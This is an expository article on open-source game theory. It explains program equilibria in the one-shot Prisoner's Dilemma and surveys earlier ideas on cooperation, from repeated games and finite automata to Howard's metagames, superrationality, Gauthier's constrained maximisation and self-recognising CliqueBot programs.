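# Open-source game theory: players that condition their moves on proofs and predictions about one another

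## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the game of choosing programs

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players can inspect one another's decision procedures before they act. In most of the literature, the players act through computer programs. Each program receives the others' source code and, before picking a move, may compare that code with its own, run it, or search for a mathematical proof about what it will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) is concerned with both software agents that read each other's code and human institutions, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. The field's best-known result is about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is played once, with no later round in which to reward or punish. Two players who would both defect in the ordinary version can sustain mutual cooperation when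 they act through programs that read each other.

### Two base games

The base game is the ordinary game that defines the players' actions and payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below lists Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

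If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Player 1 therefore gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever Player 2 does, which means that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, and papers use different numbers. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), for example, uses 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector.

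A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be pure (one action for certain) or mixed (a probability distribution over actions). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and Player 2 with probability $q$, Player 1's expected payoff is $1 - p + 2q$ and Player 2's is $1 - q + 2p$. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. So even when mixing is allowed, the only equilibrium is $p = q = 0$, where both players defect.

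Later sections also deal with how players settle on one good outcome when they rank the good outcomes differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't raise this problem, but a coordination game does. Each player chooses A or B, and both want to match, but Player 1 prefers to match on A and Player 2 on B.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

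Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses their preferred action with probability 2/3. They then fail to match with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than either player gets from either match.

### Feasible and individually rational payoffs

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some joint way of playing the base game produces it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes feasibility without correlation, where the players randomise independently, from feasibility with correlation, where their random choices may depend on each other. The distinction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because expected payoffs are linear in $p$ and $q$, so independent mixing already reaches every average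 of the four cells. It makes a large difference in the coordination game. Two players who watch the same fair coin, and both play A on heads and B on tails, get 1.5 each. Independent players cannot do this, because their expected payoffs add up to 3 only if they are certain to match, which requires them to always play the same letter. Their best equal split is 3/4 each, which they get when each player tosses a private fair coin.

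A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the player can guarantee whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting. In the coordination game it is 2/3, because Player 1 can play A with probability 1/3 and expect 2/3 whichever move Player 2 makes. Cooper and colleagues describe the minimum as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, the two minimums are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem. With three or more players, Cooper and colleagues' minimum can be higher when the opponents randomize independently.

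Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is feasible and individually rational, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. According to folk theorems, every feasible and individually rational payoff can be an equilibrium payoff in some enlarged version of the game, and program games have their own folk theorems.

One way to enlarge a game is to add only a trusted mediator who gives advice. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. The shared coin in the coordination game is an example, because a player told to play A knows that the other is about to play A, and would get 0 by playing B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting,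 whatever the mediator told the other player, so the only correlated equilibrium is certain mutual defection. Because a shared signal cannot produce cooperation in this game, Critch (2016) compares cooperation between programs with correlated equilibrium as well as with Nash equilibrium.

### The program game

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which named the concept, builds on von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. The program game uses both roles in four steps.

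1. Each player submits a program, without seeing which program the other player submits.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code as input.
3. Each program runs and outputs an action in the base game.
4. Each player receives the payoff that the base game assigns to the resulting pair of actions.

If the players submit $p_1$ and $p_2$, their actions in the base game are $p_1(p_2)$ and $p_2(p_1)$. The players' only decision is which program to submit. The program game is therefore an ordinary game with a very large payoff table, with one row for each program Player 1 could submit and one column for each program Player 2 could submit, and the usual definitions apply. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which no player gains by submitting a different program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats "open-source game" and "program game"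 as synonyms, while Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use "program meta-game" in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

The definition must also deal with programs that run forever, as happens when each of two programs begins by running the other, because the payoff table doesn't cover them. Oesterheld either restricts the players to programs that are sure to halt or counts running forever as a default action such as D. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every program halts on every other. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs of non-halting pairs undefined and consider only deviations that halt when they test for an equilibrium. The definition must also allow for self-reference, since many of the interesting programs mention their own code. Oesterheld gives each program access to its own source code, and notes that the same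 results hold without this access because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a quine).

### Constant programs and the equilibria that survive

The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot returns C against every opponent and DefectBot returns D. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses these names to distinguish the programs from the actions C and D. Every base game has a constant program for each action, so the program game contains a copy of the base game.

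Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is also a program equilibrium, so letting programs read each other can add equilibria but doesn't remove the bad ones. Suppose each player submits a constant program that always plays that player's equilibrium action. If Player 1 switches to any other program, Player 2's action stays the same, because Player 2's program ignores its input. Player 1's new program must still output some action from the base game, and no action there does better against Player 2's. Two DefectBots are therefore a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of 1 each, and both matching outcomes of the coordination game are program equilibria too. Two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3.

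The restriction to pure equilibria matters because a mixed equilibrium may not survive when players can read each other's programs. Suppose Player 2 carries out the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game by choosing a constant program at random, "always A" with probability 1/3 and "always B" with probability 2/3. Player 1 can submit a program that reads which one was chosen and plays the same letter. This doubles Player 1's expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium. Suppose instead that Player 2 submits one program that makes the random draw while it runs. Player 1's program can then read the odds but not the draw, so Player 1 can do no better than 2/3, and if Player 1 randomises in the same way, the mixed equilibrium survives. Papers differ on where they allow randomisation. As Critch and colleagues note, Tennenholtz lets programs randomise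 as they run, while Kalai and co-authors, in a later paper on commitment devices, keep the devices deterministic and let the players randomise over which device to submit.

### Where the dominance argument stops

A dominance argument compares two choices while holding the opponent's choice fixed. In the base game that choice is an action, but in the program game it is a program, which can output different actions against different opponents.

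A small example refutes the argument. Suppose Player 2 submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is exactly that of CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. Player 1 then gets the following payoffs from the two constant programs.

| Player 1 submits | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against the conditional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

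DefectBot does better by 1 against the constant programs, as in the base game, but worse by 1 against the conditional program. Player 1 still gains 1 by defecting, but the change of program also switches Player 2's action from C to D, which lowers Player 1's payoff by 2. DefectBot is therefore no longer the best choice against every opponent, and neither is any other program.

CooperateBot and the conditional program get 2 each when paired, but this is not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted the conditional program would get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead. For mutual cooperation to hold, each program has to leave the other player worse off for defecting. The oldest known program that does this, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

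None of this refutes the argument for defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, correctly states that defection is dominant if the players are opaque to each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that outputs any action the player likes and that the opponent cannot tell apart from the original. Then the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The opponent's program cannot detect the switch, so its action stays the same when the player deviates, and the dominance argument applies again.

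Letting one player see the other's move would not be enough to secure cooperation. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* contrasts open-source games with simultaneous choice, where neither player knows the other's action, and sequential choice, where one player sees the other's action before replying. In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover gains 1 by defecting after either opening, so the first mover has no reason to cooperate. The second mover could promise to return cooperation, but nothing would hold it to that promise. A submitted program is such a promise in a form the other side can check, and in the program game each side's action can depend on the other's.

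### Unexploitable programs, robust cooperation and the name of the field

Barasz and colleagues call a program $X$ unexploitable if there is no program $Y$ such that $X$ cooperates with $Y$ while $Y$ defects against $X$. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates, while CooperateBot can be exploited by DefectBot. A player with an unexploitable program never receives the payoff 0, and so always gets at least the individually rational payoff of 1. Its opponent can never receive 3, because that payoff requires defecting against a cooperator. Two deterministic, unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other are therefore a program equilibrium, since each player gets 2 and neither can get more by switching programs. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for programs that cooperate when they find a proof. It reduces much of the search for cooperative equilibria to determining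 whether two unexploitable programs will cooperate with each other.

The term "robust" is less precise. Barasz and colleagues use it for cooperation that does not require the two programs to have identical source code. An exact-copy test fails this standard, since one extra space in one of the files turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Cooperation can be more robust than this minimum requires. Programs that run their opponents treat any two opponents alike if they act alike, which Cooper and colleagues count as an advantage. Oesterheld goes further and asks that programs built on quite different principles cooperate with each other. Robustness is separate from unexploitability. For example, two CooperateBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, but anyone can exploit either of them.

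The field is older than its name. The title of Critch's 2016 preprint, "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents", does not mention open-source games. His undated blog post *osgt is weird* does use the name. It links to the preprint and places the proof in the previous year, so it probably dates from 2016 or 2017. The name reached a journal title in April 2019, with Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, whose full title ends with "Open-Source Game Theory". Duclaux and colleagues credit the term to the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, which appeared three years after that article but did argue for a wider field than the study of program equilibrium. It is easy to see that CooperateBot against DefectBot gives (C, D), but when two programs search for proofs about each other, even the outcome of a single match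 can be hard to foresee. Critch and colleagues see little sense in modelling the programs' designers as in equilibrium with one another until the designers can foresee such outcomes.

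## Repetition, conditional strategies and like-minded players, 1950s to 1986

Game theorists could explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma decades before they studied programs that read each other. Their standard explanation is that the players play the game repeatedly and see each other's past moves, so each can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash commented on a draft of the report, describing the strategy now called grim trigger and noting that it is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

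### The threshold for permanent punishment

Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on it defects in every round. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that another round follows. Two players who both use grim trigger get 2 in every round, so each expects a total of

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round. The opponent then defects for good, so the best the deviator can do afterwards is to defect as well and get 1 per round. The deviator's expected total is $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

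$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This condition is mild, since at $\delta = 1/2$ the players expect only two rounds in total, counting the present one. The calculation is the same if the game goes on forever and $\delta$ is a discount factor, which measures how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

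With these payoffs, no strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium when $\delta$ is below 1/2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it raises the pair's total by 1. In equilibrium, a player who cooperates must expect to recover that 1 in later rounds, or else they would do better to defect from now on. Let $G_t$ be the pair's expected gain over mutual defection from round $t$ onwards. The gain in round $t$ is at most $\delta G_{t+1}$, the expected gain from later rounds, so $G_t \le 2\delta G_{t+1}$. If $\delta$ is below 1/2 and $G_t$ is positive, the expected gain must keep growing by at least a constant factor each round, which is impossible because the pair can never gain more than 2 in a single round. So $G_t$ is zero and nobody ever cooperates. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete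 Information*, give the same threshold for another Prisoner's Dilemma. Below 1/2 the players defect in every equilibrium, and at exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear.

### The folk theorem for repeated games

Repetition can support other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The folk theorem, as Fudenberg and Maskin state it, covers any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the individually rational minimum. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. This version lets the players correlate their actions by conditioning them on a public random draw. Without a public draw, sufficiently patient players can get their average payoffs as close to the target as they like by cycling through different combinations of actions in the right proportions. The proof generalises grim trigger.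 Everyone plays the agreed actions until somebody deviates, and then the others hold the deviator to the minimum forever. The theorem got its name because game theorists already knew it in the 1950s, although nobody had published it.

The theorem covers unfair agreements as well as fair ones. Suppose the players agree to follow a public random draw in each round. With probability 3/4 both cooperate, and otherwise Player 1 defects while Player 2 cooperates. Player 1 then averages 2.25 and Player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 can gain 1 in any round by defecting, but permanent punishment would lower its average payoff by 0.5 in every later round, so Player 2 complies if $\delta/(1-\delta) \times 0.5 \ge 1$, which means $\delta \ge 2/3$. Player 1 would lose more from punishment and so complies at lower values of $\delta$. When $\delta \ge 2/3$, the players can also sustain equal cooperation, permanent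 mutual defection, or the mirror image of this agreement, and the theorem does not determine which one they will play.

Players may not always be willing to carry out the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they would be, since defecting is the best reply to an opponent who defects forever. In other games, holding an offender to the minimum may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to do it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, specified a punishment without this problem, in which the players return to a Nash equilibrium of the single game and stay there. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman's strategies are subgame perfect, meaning that they remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including those in which somebody has deviated. But his punishment can only support payoffs higher than those of the equilibrium to which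 the players return.

Fudenberg and Maskin remove this restriction in two-player games. After any deviation, both players hold each other to the minimum for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. With three or more players, the result requires an extra condition on the feasible payoffs so that the players who punished can be rewarded.

### A known last round

All these results require a game with no known end. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 both defect whatever happened before, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone. They also defect in round 99, because they know that cooperating then won't change what happens in round 100. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

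This version of the argument assumes that players would respond rationally even to histories that should never have happened, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. If a pair of strategies leads to some cooperation, there is a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could gain 1 by defecting instead. Both players were going to defect in every later round, earning 1 each time, and a player who defects always gets at least 1, so the switch can't lower that player's later payoffs. The pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. A mediator who gives private advice can't help either. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every correlated equilibrium of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has both players defecting in every round.

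Backward induction works with only an upper limit on the number of rounds, as long as both players know the limit, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. They can then start the argument from that limit. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they won't still be trading in a thousand years, which seems to rule out cooperation between them today. The grim trigger calculation avoids this conclusion by assuming that the probability of another round stays at $\delta$ however long the game has lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumption is odd, since it gives them a positive chance of still trading after a thousand years.

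Real players often cooperate in long games with a known end. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty could account for this. If a player who cares only about payoffs sees a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, that player may cooperate until near the end to keep the other cooperating. This explanation predicts less than it seems to, because the outcome depends on the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that varying this kind, even while keeping its probability arbitrarily small, can support the whole range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

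### Machines that cannot count to the end

Another way around backward induction is to limit the complexity of the strategies, which can be represented as finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

Suppose the game lasts $T$ rounds and the opponent uses grim trigger. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for $T-1$ rounds and defect in the last. While both sides cooperate, an automaton receives the same input every round, so if it ever returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same cycle and never defect. It therefore needs $T$ states, one for each of the $T-1$ cooperative rounds and one for the defection. An automaton with fewer states has to defect earlier or not at all. If it first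 defects in round $T-1$, it gains 1 and then loses 1 in the last round, and any earlier defection leaves it worse off. So if each player's automaton can have at least 2 but fewer than $T$ states, two grim triggers are a Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game, and both players cooperate in every round.

Neyman (1985) proved much more than this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both players' limits on the number of states lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, there is an equilibrium in mixed strategies with payoffs within $1/k$ of those for mutual cooperation. With $k = 3$, an automaton for a game of a thousand rounds could have a billion states, though a thousand rounds may not be long enough for the theorem to apply. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*,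 a later paper by Neyman, extends the result to other two-player games and requires a limit of this kind for only one of the two automata. But if the limits for both automata grow exponentially with the length of the game, at a fast enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit, which are those for mutual defection.

Simple machines do not always favour cooperation, however. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the infinitely repeated game without a fixed limit on the number of states. His players care first about their average payoff, and choose the machine with fewer states if the payoffs are equal. Two grim triggers are therefore not in equilibrium. Neither machine ever enters its punishing state, so each player prefers to delete it. That leaves a machine that always cooperates, which the opponent can exploit.

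In Rubinstein's solutions, a machine must keep using all its states in the normal course of play, so it can't reserve any of them for threats. He also requires each machine to remain the best choice throughout the game. Under these conditions, full cooperation is impossible. His players get 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one defects. They can either both defect or take turns being the only one to cooperate, which gives them an average of 1 each if they take equal turns. Neyman uses the same type of machine, but cooperation survives in his game because only Rubinstein's players have a reason, however slight, to avoid unused states.

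A player who chooses an automaton is already choosing a machine to play on their behalf, as in the program game. But an automaton reacts only to the opponent's past moves and knows nothing about the machine that produced them, so in a one-shot game it has nothing to react to. (Programs that simulate each other can recreate something close to repeated play within a single round, as later researchers found.)

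### Nigel Howard's metagame

Some theorists tried to justify cooperation in a single play of the game. In his theory of metagames, developed up to 1971, Nigel Howard let the players choose policies instead of actions. One player, Row, still chooses C or D, but the other, Column, chooses a rule that assigns an action to each of Row's actions. The four possible rules are always cooperate, always defect, match Row, and do the opposite of Row. With the standard payoffs, the game looks like this.

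| | Always C | Always D | Match | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Row has a good reason to cooperate if Column matches, but if Row cooperates, Column gets 3 from "always D" and only 2 from "match". The only equilibrium is for Row to defect and Column to choose "always D".

Howard then added another level, in which Row chooses a rule that assigns an action to each of Column's four policies. There are $2^4 = 16$ such rules. One is to cooperate if Column's policy is "match" and defect otherwise. Column's four policies have the following results against that rule.

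| Column's policy | Row's action | Column's action | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | C | C | 2 |
| **Always C** | D | C | 0 |
| **Always D** | D | D | 1 |
| **Oppose** | D | C | 0 |

Column does best by matching. Row can't improve either, because each of Row's 16 rules prescribes either C or D against a matcher. The matcher copies that move, so Row gets 2 for C or 1 for D. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

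Checking all 64 combinations in the same way shows that exactly three are equilibria in pure strategies. In two of them, Column matches and Row cooperates with the matcher, and the only difference is whether Row also cooperates with "always C". In the third, both players defect unconditionally, so the extra levels add cooperative equilibria without removing the bad one. Howard found that a cooperative equilibrium also exists if the players swap roles, and at every higher level.

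But no order of moves in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma would let the players carry out these policies. If they move at the same time, neither can respond to the other. Column's policy responds to Row's action, so Row has to act first. Row's policy responds to Column's policy, so Row has to see that policy before acting. Column must therefore announce a policy, wait for Row to cooperate, and then resist the second mover's usual temptation to defect. The metagame excludes this temptation because it treats Column's policy as fixed once chosen.

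The players also can't simply condition on each other's actions. If Row matches Column while Column does the opposite of Row, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both players match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, which don't determine which one occurs. Howard's levels avoid these problems because each new policy responds only to choices from the level below. But the theory doesn't specify which level two real players are on or which of them should be the matcher.

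### The symmetry argument

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s for cooperating without any conditional policy. Suppose both players are completely rational and fully informed, and each knows this about the other. Since they face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1. A rational player should therefore cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". According to Barasz and colleagues, he held that knowing the other player has similar cognitive abilities should be enough to support it.

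The argument assumes that the players know a lot about each other's reasoning, but not that they can see each other's choices. Critics reply that one player's choice has no causal effect on the other's, even if the opponent is an exact replica, and that a player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the replica does.

The two sides use different probabilities. Suppose the players choose the same action with probability $r$, whichever action it is. If I treat my own choice as evidence about the other player's, I expect $2r$ from cooperating and $3(1-r) + r = 3 - 2r$ from defecting, so I should cooperate if $r$ is above 3/4. If instead I hold fixed the probability $s$ that the other player cooperates, I expect $2s$ from cooperating and $1 + 2s$ from defecting, so I should always defect. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or take it along with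 a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. David Lewis argued that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a close replica faces a Newcomb problem, and philosophers still disagree about both.

Exchanging source code avoids the dispute, because Player 1's choice of program causally affects what Player 2's program does. Someone who thinks it is rational to defect against a replica can still accept mutual cooperation between programs.

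Even if the symmetry argument is valid, it only applies when the players can do well by acting alike. In the coordination game from the previous section, Player 1 prefers to match on A and Player 2 on B. If both follow the rule "choose your own favourite", or both follow "give way to the other", they fail to match and get 0. Without a shared signal, the best rule they can both follow is to toss private coins, which gives them only 3/4 each on average. Both would get more from a sure match, but like-minded players have no way to decide whose favourite to choose.

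### Constrained maximisation

In 1986 David Gauthier defended a more selective kind of cooperation as part of a theory of morality. His constrained maximiser cooperates with people she can recognise as cooperators and defects against everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule this way: cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did, and otherwise defect. In Howard's table, this rule is the Row policy that cooperates with both "match" and "always C".

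Gauthier's argument depends on transparency, meaning that players can see each other's intentions. If they are fully transparent, a constrained maximiser gets a payoff of 2 from others like her and 1 from plain maximisers, who always defect in a single play. A plain maximiser gets only 1 from anybody, since no constrained maximiser will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser therefore does better than a plain one as long as there are other constrained maximisers.

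Nobody thinks that people are fully transparent, so it matters how well they can recognise each other. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability $p$ and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a plain maximiser for a cooperator with probability $q$, and then gets 0 while he gets 3. With the standard payoffs, the two types expect:

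- constrained maximiser: $f(1+p) + (1-f)(1-q)$
- plain maximiser: $f(1+2q) + (1-f)$

The constrained maximiser does better if $p > q(1 + 1/f)$. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they wrongly trust a plain maximiser. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must be above 11. Even a constrained maximiser who always recognised the others would then do worse than a plain maximiser if she wrongly trusted one plain maximiser in ten. So constrained maximisation can be the better strategy for people who are only partly transparent, but a few of them in a population of defectors need very good judgement. Later researchers built more detailed models of players who are only partly visible to each other.

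The main objection is that a player disposed to cooperate may still defect. Once the other player has recognised her as a cooperator and is about to cooperate, the constrained maximiser would gain 1 by defecting. If she is rational in the ordinary sense she will do so, and a player who can see this has no reason to trust her intention to cooperate. Transparent players may therefore need to bind themselves to a rule they cannot revise when the time comes to act, which is hard for people but automatic for a submitted program.

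The rule also doesn't settle what happens when two constrained maximisers meet. Each cooperates if the other would, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rule. Peter Danielson, who treated such rules as algorithms, wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation and cooperates with its own copy. A more literal version, which tries to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, may run forever against its own copy.

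## Players as machines that read each other's code, 1984 to 1998

In the 1980s, a few theorists replaced the loose assumption that players know each other's reasoning with an exact one: each player is a computer program that receives the other's full text before it moves. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) modeled players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and suggested that they might exchange Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a machine's complete description.

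Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperation by assuming that both players reason alike. Binmore, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, argued that a player must also be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had also played correctly. A rational player should be able to exploit bad play, and reading the opponent's program shows how it will play.

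### A tournament of masked players

J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the exchange of programs to examine Rapoport's argument. (Howard was at the London School of Economics and is not the Nigel Howard who developed metagames.) He imagined a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with the standard payoffs. Several copies of each program take part, and every player meets every other once. The players wear masks, so nobody can reward or punish an individual for past behaviour, but each can read its opponent's program.

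Two programs that simulate each other would never choose a move, so Howard requires every program to answer within a time limit. His own program, MIRROR, makes no predictions and only compares the text of its opponent's source code with its own. Barasz and colleagues later renamed it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

```
CliqueBot(opponent's source code):
    if opponent's source code = my own source code:
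        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

Suppose five CliqueBots and five DefectBots enter the tournament. Each DefectBot plays nine games of mutual defection and scores 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. If $k$ CliqueBots enter a field of DefectBots, each scores $k-1$ points more than a DefectBot, so a single CliqueBot ties with the defectors and two are enough to beat them. David Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to judge other players very accurately when they were rare, but CliqueBots can always distinguish a copy from a defector by comparing texts.

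Just before his paper went to print, Howard learned that Preston McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had reached the same result independently. McAfee's 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", was still unpublished.

### How a program can contain its own description

The pseudocode assumes that a program can refer to its own source code. It can't simply store a complete copy of its text, because the copy would be as long as the whole program and leave no room for any instructions. Howard's solution is a program in two halves. The first half consists of instructions, and the second half repeats those instructions in quotation marks. In essence, the instructions are:

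1. Check that the opponent's text begins with the passage quoted at the end of this program.
2. Check that the rest of the opponent's text is the same passage in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, the two programs are identical, so cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The program stores only half of its text but can check the whole by using that half twice, a technique programmers call quining. Howard also wrote the self-recognition test in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final line to mark the end.

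Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that the technique works for any program. Let $f$ be a computable rule that takes a program's text and an input, and returns an output. Then there is a program $p$ such that

$$p(x) = f(p, x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The program $p$ behaves as if it had been given its own text. It is built from a program $g$ that takes two inputs, $y$ and $x$. The program $g$ writes out the text of "program $y$ with its first input fixed as $y$", then applies $f$ to that text and $x$. Then $p$ is "program $g$ with its first input fixed as $g$". When $p$ runs, the text it writes out is its own, so its output is $f(p, x)$. CliqueBot is the case in which $f(p, x)$ is C if $x = p$ and D otherwise. Barasz and colleagues use a similar tool, the diagonal lemma, for players that are logical formulas instead of programs.

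### Why no deviation pays, and why one space matters

Two CliqueBots have identical texts, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If Player 1 submits any other program, Player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so Player 1 gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Every deviation therefore lowers Player 1's payoff by at least 1. The same holds for Player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. It always halts because it only compares two finite texts.

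CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference doesn't affect what the program does. Howard pointed out that a programmer could insert a few extra spaces in one line, with a matching change in the data, and get a new program that recognises itself but not the original. The two versions would defect against each other even though their programmers had the same plan, as would two CliqueBots written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

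The players therefore need to agree on an exact text beforehand. If there are $n$ equally natural versions of CliqueBot and each player picks one at random, they cooperate with probability $1/n$, and each has an expected payoff of $1 + 1/n$. With ten versions that is 1.1, barely more than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs with little else in common could cooperate. He used this idea to answer the objection that two players with the same program are one individual and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the comparison would have to establish that the opponent's program actually uses the subroutine, because a defector could include a matching subroutine in its text and never run it.

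The "green-beard effect" in biology has a similar weakness. A gene gives its carriers both a visible mark and a tendency to help others with the mark, so mutants with the mark but not the tendency can exploit the helpers. Howard notes that comparing full program texts avoids this problem, because the mark is the program itself. A player could also keep a list of acceptable texts, but then someone has to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work this out themselves.

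### Faster machines

A program that predicts its opponent can cooperate more widely than one that compares texts. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to simulate programs on slower ones, and that copies the move it predicts. He called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. A slow program scores 2 points against it by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the slow program's author should make it cooperate. The slow program is like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and the fast program is like the predictor. If each slow program cooperates only with fast programs and its own copies, the fast programs do best because every program cooperates with them.

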